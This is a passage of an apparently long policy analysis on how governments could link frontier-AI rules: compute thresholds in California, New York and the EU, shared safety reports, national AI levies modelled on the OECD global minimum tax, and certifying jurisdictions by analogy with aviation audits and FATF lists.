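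The three laws also count computation differently. California and New York include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU's Recital 111 also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. Two accurate reports on the same model could therefore give different totals.

New York copied California's definitions. Its legislature first passed a version that identified large developers by their spending on computation and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that closely track California's law. The amendments use California's revenue test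 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

The two states have harmonised their rules, but neither recognises compliance with the other's. A large developer can use much of the same material in both states, but it must still report an incident to each, and New York's deadline comes 12 days earlier. New York also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. It resembles a business registration more than a safety licence, and a foreign regulator would learn very little about the model from it.

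### Counting the operations in a training run

Developers can estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

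Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The total is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold but only 36 per cent of the threshold in California and New York. The developer would have to notify the EU, but neither state would treat the model as a frontier model. If the EU agreed to accept Californian reports, it would receive none for this model because California does not require any. Unless California lowered its threshold, a link between the two would help only with models above 10^26.

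If the developer later used more than another 6.4 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and the state laws would apply. A report filed after the original run would then be out of date.

The formula must also use the right parameter count, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below all three thresholds. A report that gave only the total would make the computation look ten times as large.

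### What training compute misses

A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can usually tell before training whether a model will cross it. But compute is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and it has become less reliable. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that models have become much better at complex problems through training after the main run and extra computation while they answer. The paper defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold.

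The training total does not include extra computation a model uses while answering. The 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If its developer lets it generate 100,000 tokens before it answers, it uses 100 times as many operations and may solve much harder problems, but its training total is still 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Distillation is another gap, because a developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one that has many of the same skills. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes only 3 × 10^24 operations, even if the tokens came from a model trained with far more than 10^26. New York's earlier text explicitly covered distilled models, as the National Law Review explained, but the amended definitions do not mention them. The EU would count the computation used to generate the training data, but not the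 much larger amount used to train the model that produced it.

Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so more of these models fall below a fixed threshold over time. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, with its first assessment due by January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt any change. If two countries recognise each other's reports, they will need a way to update their thresholds together, or one will stop requiring reports that the other still wants.

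A compute threshold works better for deciding which developers must report than for judging whether a model is safe, because a model above it may be harmless and one below it may be dangerous. The report therefore has to include more than the number of operations.

### What a shared report would have to contain

The current American transparency reports, required by SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would not be enough because neither law requires them to include the amount of training computation. They cover matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The AI Act requires developers to record training computation in their technical documentation, which the AI Office can request.

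For a regulator abroad to rely on a report, it would need at least:

- the exact version of the model and a list of later changes;
- the total training computation, how the developer calculated it and what it left out;
- the number and type of chips, and how long they ran;
- any other model whose answers the developer used for training;
- the results of safety tests, with the settings and the access that testers had;
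- serious incidents since release;
- a description of anything the developer withheld.

The chip data would let the regulator check the developer's total. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used 16,000 chips for 65 days. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40 per cent of that, the chips performed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in total. A reported total of 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold, would not fit those records. The check fails if the developer hides some of its chips, so a regulator would still need electricity records, cloud bills or inspections to catch fraud.

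Few countries are ready to exchange this kind of information. The World Internet Conference judged that only 7 of 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders, and only 6 had them for reporting incidents and near misses. It relied on public documents, so it may have missed confidential channels between governments.

### Protecting secrets

Developers will not want foreign officials to learn how they train their models, and some test results could help an attacker. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports go to the state confidentially and are exempt from its public-records law.

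These protections were written for domestic use. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to foreign regulators. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, but New York cannot stop another country from releasing them under that country's law.

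Article 78 of the AI Act gives the EU a clearer route by allowing the Commission and EU governments to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it adequately. Tax authorities already exchange companies' reports on comparable terms. For AI, California would probably have to amend its law before it could promise the EU the same access in return.

A regulator could also keep the full report and tell its partners only that the model exceeded a threshold, passed a specified test or had a serious incident. This would protect the developer's methods, but the partners could not check the conclusion. The Canadian institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly while withholding details such as biological-weapons questions and techniques for getting around safeguards. That seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary reports, though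 a partner deciding whether to block a dangerous model may need the withheld details.

### Lower costs and the easiest approver

Recognition reduces duplicate work. If five countries each required their own $4 million test, accepting a single test would save a developer $16 million. A frontier developer might value the shorter wait more than the money. The savings would matter most to small companies, but the fuller duties in California and New York apply only above $500 million in revenue, and companies of that size can afford to file the same report twice. A stronger reason for recognition is that governments have few people who can test frontier models, and those people could work on different risks instead of repeating one another's tests.

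Developers may choose whichever approver is easiest to satisfy. Suppose each of five institutes has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If all five test the model independently, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all rely on one institute's test, the chance is 1 in 5. If the weakest institute instead misses 40 per cent of such capabilities and the developer chooses it, the chance is 2 in 5.

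These figures overstate the benefit of separate tests. Institutes that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, and the network's common guidance could make their tests more alike. Separate approval also does little to contain harm that crosses borders, since a developer that four countries refuse can still release its model in a fifth. Recognition would still make this worse, because the fifth country's approval would then count in the other four.

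European product regulation has long had this problem. Manufacturers choose and pay a notified body to certify a product, and one body's certificate lets them sell it throughout the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *British Medical Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as makers of a hip implant with a dangerous design and found an assessor willing to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of the bodies that assess medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for giving similar work to private assessors that have contracts with the companies they assess.

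The AI Act provides some protection against developers shopping around for a lenient assessor. A developer that asks a notified body to assess a high-risk system must declare that it has not made the same application to another. Notified bodies must also tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a developer's quality management system. Governments that recognised each other's frontier tests could adopt both rules and assign the tester themselves instead of letting the developer choose. They would also need to retest some models without warning, because sharing refusals would not expose an approver that never refuses anyone.

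If governments accepted each other's test results but made their own approval decisions, developers would keep most of the savings, because they would not have to repeat the slow and expensive testing. Each government could still refuse a model whose results it considered too risky, which would limit the damage from a lax approver. Before governments accept each other's approvals outright, they should have agreed on how strict to be and seen their partners refuse unsafe models. No government yet has a public record of such refusals for frontier AI.

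## Connecting national AI levies

A government needs much less trust to recognise a foreign levy than a foreign safety approval, which requires relying on another regulator's judgement about a model. To recognise a levy, it only has to know how much a firm paid abroad, which it can subtract from its own charge. Each country still collects its own money, so linking levies doesn't require a world tax authority.

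### Credits, top-ups and border charges

Suppose a firm based in country A uses some of its compute in country B. Governments could connect their levies in three ways.

| Method | What A charges | Firms it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | A's own rate, minus what the firm paid in B | Those based in A |
| Top-up | An agreed minimum rate, minus what the firm paid in B | Those based in A |
| Border charge | A's own rate, minus what the firm paid abroad, on the compute behind its sales in A | Any that sell in A |

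Credits and top-ups both give B a reason to raise its own rate. Suppose the agreed minimum, or floor, is 10 per unit of compute and the firm uses 100 units in B.

| B's rate | Firm pays B | Firm pays A | Firm's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |

If B charges 4, A collects the other 6. If B raises its rate to 10, the firm's total bill stays the same, but B keeps all the money. Staying at 4 would give A 600 with no benefit to B. In general, if the floor is *m* and B's rate is *t*, A collects *m* − *t* per unit whenever *t* is below *m*, and the firm pays the larger of *m* and *t*.

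Without the top-up, a rise from 4 to 10 would cost the firm another 600, and B might worry that the firm would move its computing elsewhere. The top-up removes that worry and works without B signing anything, whereas Weitzman's common price needs every country's agreement.

But A's top-up doesn't cover firms based in a country that has no top-up of its own. If many developers were based there, B could still attract them with a low rate. Other countries would need a right to collect the missing 6, or A would have to charge those firms at its border.

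### The 15 per cent minimum tax

The global minimum tax on corporate profits, or Pillar Two, is the main real-world test of a top-up. More than 135 states agreed on the plan in October 2021, in talks hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million, which should pay an effective rate of at least 15 per cent in each country where they operate.

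Suppose such a group earns €200 million in country B and pays €10 million in tax there, an effective rate of 5 per cent. The rules first deduct an allowance for staff and physical assets in B, say €20 million, because they aim mainly at profits that a group can easily shift between countries. The top-up is then 10 per cent of the remaining €180 million, or €18 million. OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) sets out who may collect it:

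1. B can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If B doesn't, the country of the group's ultimate parent company can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If that country has no such rule, the right passes to the country of the next parent company down the ownership chain.
3. If no parent's country collects it, other countries where the group operates share it under the undertaxed profits rule, according to how much of the group's real activity each one hosts.

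The group owes €18 million whichever country collects it, so B gains nothing by leaving the money to others. Governments seem to have understood this. By January 2026, 46 jurisdictions had a domestic top-up tax, including most low-tax and no-tax jurisdictions, according to Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026).

### Deciding which national laws count

The parent's country has to know that B's tax meets the common standard before it gives up its claim. If each government judged this for itself, two might tax the same profit, or each might leave it to the other. The participating countries therefore review each other's laws jointly.

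A full review takes time, so the members start with a provisional one. B certifies that its law produces the agreed results and sends a summary to the OECD, which shares it with all the members. Any member may raise questions, even one that has not adopted the tax. If nobody does, or B answers them satisfactorily, its law qualifies provisionally. The members can refuse only if all but one of them agree, so B can't block a refusal alone but can with one ally. If the members can't agree, B's certification stands, though it may face an earlier full review.

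The full review should begin within two years of the law taking effect, and the members also monitor how B applies the law. If B loses its status, the loss is not retroactive. This procedure favours quick recognition over strictness. That is reasonable for a tax, because a mistake only costs some revenue until the full review corrects it. Mistakenly approving a dangerous AI model could be much harder to reverse.

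Recognition still depends on national law. In Australia, for example, a minister must issue a notice listing the foreign taxes that qualify for one of the simplified procedures, so the OECD's list has no direct effect there.

Sharing the underlying data has been slower. Each group is supposed to file one return, which tax authorities then exchange. By 18 May 2026, six weeks before the first returns were due, only 28 of the 38 jurisdictions that applied the tax for 2024 had signed the exchange agreement, according to KPMG's *OECD clarifies GloBE Information Return central filing* (2026). Some of the 28 had not activated it.

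### A negotiated template with national laws

The minimum tax combines the two routes to common rules. Governments jointly negotiated the rate, the definition of profit and the order in which countries can claim the tax, as they would for a global instrument. But no country has to adopt it. Countries that do must follow the template, and all members accept that others may apply the tax to their companies. Each adopting country passes its own law, so the tax could start in 2024 without waiting for a fixed number of ratifications.

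Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 deal, would have given countries where large companies have customers a share of the right to tax their profits. It needed a multilateral convention, which has never taken effect, and the United States suspended its participation in the talks in January 2025. Meanwhile, more than 55 jurisdictions had enacted the minimum tax, according to Bruegel. This favours the hybrid, though Pillar One was also harder to agree on because it would have moved tax revenue away from the home countries of the most profitable companies, while the minimum tax lets any country that adopts it collect more.

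The OECD estimated that the tax raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of the world's corporate tax receipts, the American radio station WDEZ reported. That is about $90 billion to $124 billion, well below the $155 billion to $192 billion a year that the OECD had predicted in 2024. Its researchers compared groups just above the €750 million threshold with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The larger groups' tax rates rose, and the researchers found little sign that those groups cut investment or jobs.

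The free-market Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* draws a different lesson from the same research. Because tax rates rose less clearly for companies not covered by an income inclusion rule, it argues that countries could have got much the same result by each taxing their own multinationals. The United States did introduce a minimum tax on foreign profits by itself in 2017. But the OECD's comparison can't show what would have happened without coordination, because the groups above the threshold were operating when dozens of countries had adopted the same rules. A country acting alone would also have had more reason to fear that its companies would move their headquarters.

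### The exemption for American companies

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the global tax deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. He mainly objected that other countries might tax American groups under the undertaxed profits rule. Congress then drafted a retaliatory tax, section 899, on investors from countries that did so. It dropped the proposal in June 2025, after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups. The economist Gabriel Zucman, then director of the EU Tax Observatory, called that agreement "pathetic and scandalous", according to Agence Europe's *Controversial G7 agreement on tax treatment for US multinationals*.

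The 147 members of the wider negotiating group adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026 as part of the "side-by-side" package. From the 2026 financial year, multinationals based in a country with an approved tax system can opt out of both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. They must still pay domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they operate.

The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) lists the conditions for approval. A country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent and a minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on profits reported in financial accounts. It must also tax its companies' foreign profits and credit them for domestic top-up taxes paid abroad. There must be no "material risk" that its groups pay less than 15 per cent overall, either at home or on their combined foreign profits.

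Any member can apply in 2027 or 2028, but only the United States has qualified so far. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, argue that the negotiators designed the conditions to match existing American law.

American law differs from the global rules mainly because it lets companies average their foreign tax rates. Milin and Georges imagine a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the global rules, it owes another $15 on its untaxed profit. If the United States also had a 15 per cent rate, the company would owe only $10 under the American system, because it has already paid 10 per cent on average. If it had paid $30 in the first country, it would owe nothing more under the American system but still $15 under the global one. American companies can therefore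 keep some profits in tax havens if they pay enough tax elsewhere.

### Did the exemption save the tax or weaken it?

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, takes the more favourable view. It regrets the special treatment but thinks the minimum tax could have unravelled without a deal. The domestic top-up taxes survived, and they apply to American groups in most places where those groups might otherwise pay very little tax.

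Countries have also kept adopting the tax since the package. Curaçao had passed its law by September 2026 (King's College London, *King's academic's advice influences major tax legislation in Curaçao*). Monaco has introduced a 15 per cent minimum for certain large multinationals (Povey, 2026, *Large multinationals face new minimum tax in Monaco*). Ireland expects to collect €5 billion from the tax next year (The Irish Times, 2026, *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*).

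Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect windfalls too. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) quotes a Guernsey minister who said fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. Speck also cites the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey, who cautions that the havens' revenue is a poor measure of success. It matters more whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits.

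The case that the exemption weakened the tax is also strong. Many American groups own their European subsidiaries through British companies, and Britain could once have collected the top-up on those subsidiaries' profits. Bloomberg Tax's *UK, EU Must Grapple With Implications of OECD Side-by-Side Deal* says it no longer can, even if the United States collects too little. Verfassungsblog (2026) mentions a rumoured loss of €120 million for the Netherlands, about a quarter of the €450 million it had expected from the tax.

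The less visible drawback of exemptions is that they give low-tax countries less reason to keep their own top-up taxes. With the earlier floor of 10, suppose B hosts 100 units of compute from firms based in A and 100 from firms based in C. At a rate of 10, B collects 2,000. If A and C both top up, B can't attract firms by cutting its rate to 4, because they would all still pay 10. But if C's firms are exempt, the cut saves them 6 a unit. B's revenue falls to 800 at first, and C's firms would have to quadruple their compute in B to bring it back to 2,000. The cut would be a bad bet for most countries, but it could tempt one that hosted mainly exempt firms or cared more about jobs than revenue.

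The package limits this temptation. A domestic top-up tax qualifies only if the country applies it to all groups alike, so B couldn't cut the rate for C's firms alone. The members have also promised to examine the system's effects by 2029 and act on any substantial risks.

The same package weakened the minimum rate for everyone by letting companies use more tax breaks without triggering a top-up. Subsidies can undercut a common carbon price in the same way. The qualifying tax breaks are normally limited to 5.5 per cent of payroll or of the depreciation of physical assets in a country, whichever is greater, so a company with a €100 million payroll there could receive at least €5.5 million.

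So far, the exemption seems to have been an acceptable compromise, because the domestic top-up taxes have survived and spread. But it is too early to be confident, because the OECD's revenue estimate covers 2024, before the exemption began, and companies may take years to change where they report profits.

An equivalent exemption would weaken an AI levy much more. American groups report large profits in countries with their own top-up taxes, so they still pay those taxes. But American developers do much of their training at home. If the United States charged nothing for that compute and other governments had promised not to top up, nobody would collect the levy on it.

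### The EU's border carbon charge

A border charge can reach foreign producers even if their own government charges nothing. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has applied since 1 January 2026 to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price that follows the EU carbon market. They can subtract a carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

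Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne and the producer paid €20 a tonne at home. At the full rate, the importer owes 2 × (€80 − €20), or €120. If the producer's government refunded half of what it paid, the credit for that payment falls from €20 to €10 a tonne and the importer owes €140. The EU gives no credit for costly environmental rules that set no explicit carbon price.

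Actual bills will be much lower at first because the EU is phasing in the border charge until 2034, as it withdraws the many free allowances that European producers still receive. Importers start buying certificates for 2026 in February 2027. Goods from countries whose carbon markets are linked to the EU's, such as Switzerland, are exempt.

The credit encourages other governments to price carbon, but less strongly than the minimum tax encourages domestic top-ups. If a country sells a tenth of its steel to the EU, a national carbon price lets it keep the money the EU would otherwise collect on that tenth. But its producers also have to pay the price on the other nine-tenths, which the EU would never have charged. Producers could instead send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Even so, the charge has probably had some influence. Turkey, which exports a lot of steel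 to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own carbon market.

A border charge on AI would be harder to calculate than one on carbon. A steelmaker releases more carbon for each extra tonne it exports, but a developer trains a model once and can then sell access to it everywhere. If ten countries each charged for the whole training run, the developer would pay for it ten times. The countries would have to divide the training compute among themselves, perhaps by each one's share of the model's sales. A developer that used 1,000 units of compute and made 30 per cent of the model's sales in country A would then pay A for 300 units.

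Collecting the money would be easier, because many governments already make foreign companies collect sales taxes on digital services. But if a developer lets others download its model for free, there may be no sale to tax.

### Does any country tax AI?

No government appears to tax AI compute or the risk that a model creates. The closest measures are several European countries' taxes on the revenue of large digital platforms and a United States tariff on certain advanced AI chips. The platform taxes don't depend on how much computation the platforms use. The tariff, imposed in January 2026 at 25 per cent, exempted chips for American data centres.

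Many governments give data centres tax breaks. More than 30 American states have offered them exemptions from sales tax. If a state charged an AI levy and kept such an exemption, the effective rate could be far below the official one.

The best-known proposals would mainly share the gains from AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies might pay the government about 3 per cent of their revenue from model use. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Either could fund help for people who lose their jobs, but neither would charge more for a dangerous model than for a safe one with the same commercial effects.

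Taxing risk directly would require an estimate of how much damage a model might do and how likely that damage is. Governments and companies disagree too much about catastrophic risk to settle on such a figure soon. Compute is easier to measure, though it is a poor guide to danger.

Any levy that fell mainly on American developers would also risk retaliation. Bruegel notes that the United States has threatened countries such as France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom over their digital taxes.

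### What a common tax base would need

A floor of 10 per unit means little unless countries count the same units. Suppose country A counts arithmetic operations and country B counts hours of chip use, with units defined so that a training run comes to 40 in both. The developer then switches to less precise arithmetic, which lets its chips perform twice as many operations an hour. The run still counts as 40 units in A but only 20 in B. B still charges 10 per unit, but it collects only 200, or 5 for each of A's units. A would have to collect another 200 to bring the total up to the floor.

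Countries would also have to agree whether to charge for training alone or also for running finished models. Charging for both would cover the computation models use while answering, but it would tax ordinary use and require records from many more data centres.

A country could charge the levy to the developer or to the cloud company that owns the chips, and two countries that chose differently might charge for the same run twice. They would also need a rule for synthetic training data, since one developer may already have paid the levy on the computation that generated it. Before comparing rates, they would have to deduct refunds and subsidies.

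Large companies already prepared audited accounts, so negotiators of the minimum tax could start from the profits in those accounts and adjust them. Developers have no comparable audited accounts of their compute, so governments would probably need several years of common, inspected reporting before they could charge a levy that other countries would accept.

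## Certifying whole jurisdictions against a common floor

Under the global minimum tax, governments write their own laws to a shared template, and the members jointly decide whose laws qualify. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes something similar for AI safety. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum standards and certify the states that apply them. National regulators would still license developers, and certified states would restrict AI trade with uncertified ones.

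### Standards, licences and audits

The IAIO would draft its standards with national regulators and companies. Each state would then write them into its own law and could add stricter rules. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards should require three kinds of national licence:

- one for developing and releasing a frontier model, whose developer would first describe the training data, methods and hardware to the regulator;
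- one for companies that train large models, which would have to show good security and a record of compliance;
- one for large data centres, which would have to account for their chips, report frontier training and turn away unlicensed developers.

The data-centre licence supports the other two, because a developer that avoided the regulator would still need someone's chips.

The paper's example thresholds, 10^24 FLOP for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre, are now mainly of historical interest because current laws set much higher compute thresholds. At 10^24 FLOP, the paper's proposal would only require a licence, whereas the later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

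IAIO auditors would check whether a state had adopted the standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. A state that copied the licensing rules word for word would pass an audit of its statutes, but it should fail an audit of its results if its regulator had four employees and had never refused a licence.

Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to audit states instead of developers partly to protect secrets. Inspectors from rival countries who examined a frontier developer might learn how to copy its models. If only the home regulator sees the details, less can leak, but the IAIO then has to judge the regulator's work without seeing much of the evidence. Trager and colleagues suggest following the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which lets only a few employees see the intelligence that governments share with it. A government could also recommend a standard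 without revealing the technical reason for it, though other governments would find that less persuasive.

### Import bans and chip controls

Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from an uncertified state. They could fairly easily block a model sold as an online service, because they would know who developed it. Ordinary goods would be much harder to screen. A pump designed with help from a model trained in an uncertified state looks like any other pump. Forestry certifiers handle a similar problem by tracing wood through every company that handles it, but a design file may carry no record of the model used. A workable import ban would probably cover AI services and products that contain a model, but not goods that AI only helped to design.

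Certified states could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified ones. This would be easier to enforce because chips are physical objects and few companies make the most advanced ones. The suppliers would need what export-control officials call a "no undercut" policy, under which one country does not make a sale that another has refused. But chips that a state already owns would keep working, and the controls would have little effect on a state that could make its own.

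### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Governments often fail to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the cost to others. Suppose six states have joined the scheme. Access to each state's market is worth the following amount a year to every other member:

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of access to its market ($ billion) | 40 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

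Applying the safety rules costs each member $10 billion. F stops applying them and loses its certificate. If trade restrictions are voluntary, D has little reason to impose any, because it would lose $5 billion of trade with F and add only slightly to the pressure on F. The other members can reason the same way, so F may face no penalty.

Trager and colleagues' solution is to require every certified state to restrict trade with uncertified ones. If D keeps trading with F, it loses its own certificate and its access to A, B, C and E, worth $85 billion. D will therefore give up the $5 billion from trading with F. States would now have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them.

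This doesn't remove the political problem entirely, because the IAIO still has to take away D's certificate, and its board might hesitate if D had powerful allies.

The requirement also makes the exit of a large market more dangerous. The table shows what B would gain each year, minus the cost of the safety rules if it stays.

| State that leaves | B's gain if it stays | B's gain if it leaves too |
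| --- | --- | --- |
| F | $65 billion | $5 billion |
| A | $30 billion | $40 billion |

B would stay if F left, but if A left, B would have to choose between A and the four other members, and A is worth more. C would make the same choice, and once B and C had gone, D, E and F would do better by following them. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off such a cascade, leaving only a voluntary version of the agreement, or none.

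A could threaten to leave unless the others accept weaker standards. It gains $50 billion by staying and nothing by leaving alone, but $60 billion if everyone else leaves too. These figures leave out the safety that all six would lose, which would give A a reason to stay if its government took the danger seriously. Under voluntary enforcement, B could keep trading with both sides, so A's exit would do less damage, but small states would also lose less by breaking the rules.

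### How aviation penalises weak regulators

Aviation has used a similar design for decades. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits national regulators, but it cannot ground an airline, so national governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign regulators itself and puts those that fail ICAO's standards in Category 2.

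Trager and colleagues write that the FAA can then prohibit a country's airlines from operating in the United States. The usual penalty is milder. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines that already fly there may continue their current services under closer surveillance but can't expand or change them. Airlines from a country with no existing flights can't start any unless they lease an aircraft and crew from an approved airline.

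Mexico's downgrade in May 2021 also stopped American airlines from selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names, as the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) explains. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023 after more than two years of joint work, including several visits by American experts, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA downgraded Malaysia in November 2019 and restored its Category 1 rating in October 2022 after reviewing improvements in the country's oversight.

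These cases are good evidence that limited trade penalties, combined with technical help, can change how a regulator works, though not always quickly. In April 2025 the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and the shared regulator of six Eastern Caribbean countries in Category 2.

AI regulators could copy the freeze. If a state lost its certificate, its existing models could stay on the market under closer supervision, but its developers couldn't release new ones abroad. This would spare hospitals and companies a sudden loss of service, but it would be the wrong response if the danger came from an existing model.

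### What the aviation audits have changed

ICAO's auditors have used up to 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares average scores for 159 states over ten years.

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
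| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States have improved more at setting up oversight systems than at using them. Scores for laws, institutions, staff and guidance rose by 9.6 percentage points on average, while scores for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems rose by only 3.7. The largest gain was in qualified staff, so the improvement went beyond written rules. In Western and Central Africa, states averaged 83 per cent for legislation but only 36 per cent for resolving safety problems.

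Regulators can also get worse. When ICAO compared each state's latest audit with its previous one, 50 scores had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15. An AI certificate would therefore need an expiry date. Auditors would also need the power to insist on a visit. Between 2022 and 2024 ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request, and it has never audited six of its members.

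It is much harder to show that the audits prevented crashes. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. But ICAO began its universal audits only in 1999, after decades of improvements in engines, navigation and training. ICAO itself attributes the later fall in fatal accidents to audits, technology and other safety measures. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an earlier ICAO finding that audit scores correlated with accident rates. Richer countries can afford both better regulators and newer aircraft, so the correlation does not show whether the audits themselves reduced accidents.

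The history also suggests that one large market can start assessing other jurisdictions before the international body is ready. The FAA started assessing foreign regulators in 1992, seven years before ICAO began its universal audits.

### Shipping audits and money-laundering lists

The International Maritime Organization audits states' oversight of shipping. If a state falls short, foreign ports can inspect, detain or turn away its ships. Trager and colleagues cite the organisation's view that the economic consequences can be "serious and far reaching", but they give no figures on whether the audits made ships safer. Shipping is therefore better evidence that governments will accept such audits than that the audits work. Port inspections can also catch faults that a ship's home regulator missed. States with certified AI regimes would need a similar check, such as testing a sample of one another's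 models.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on public lists. Its grey list names states that have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them, and its blacklist names the worst cases. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. These figures measure laws and regulations, and FATF separately rates how well countries use them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering itself has fallen.

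FATF's influence on national laws is clearer than the reason for it. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that banks and investors take a listing as a sign that a country is risky, and that its government changes policy to keep their money. A Lawfare review of her later book describes how a country's own banks also press the government to comply. But *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) re-examined the statistical evidence for such market pressure and called the existing findings mixed.

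The Inter-American Development Bank's *Do Warnings Change Behavior* points out that the effect is hard to measure because banks may become cautious while FATF is still evaluating a country. The threat of economic harm can also encourage compliance even if the actual harm is small. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and civil society groups using this threat to press governments to comply.

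A public list of weak AI regulators would be cheap to produce and would need no trade ban, but it would probably have less effect at first than FATF's list. Banks already risk large fines for handling criminal money, so they have a reason to care about FATF's list. Investors face no comparable penalty for backing an AI developer whose home regulator is weak. Organizations that publish such lists also tend to be more lenient with powerful states. FATF has never listed the United States, although its 2016 evaluation found American rules on company ownership non-compliant.

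### How large the penalty would have to be

Trager and colleagues don't estimate how severe trade restrictions would have to be to make states join. Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) makes that estimate for carbon. Members of his club charge at least an agreed carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on the carbon emitted in making each product because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

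In one example, the price is $25 a tonne, all the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow.

| | US joins | US stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion a year | +$7.0 billion a year |
| 4 per cent tariff | +$35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year |

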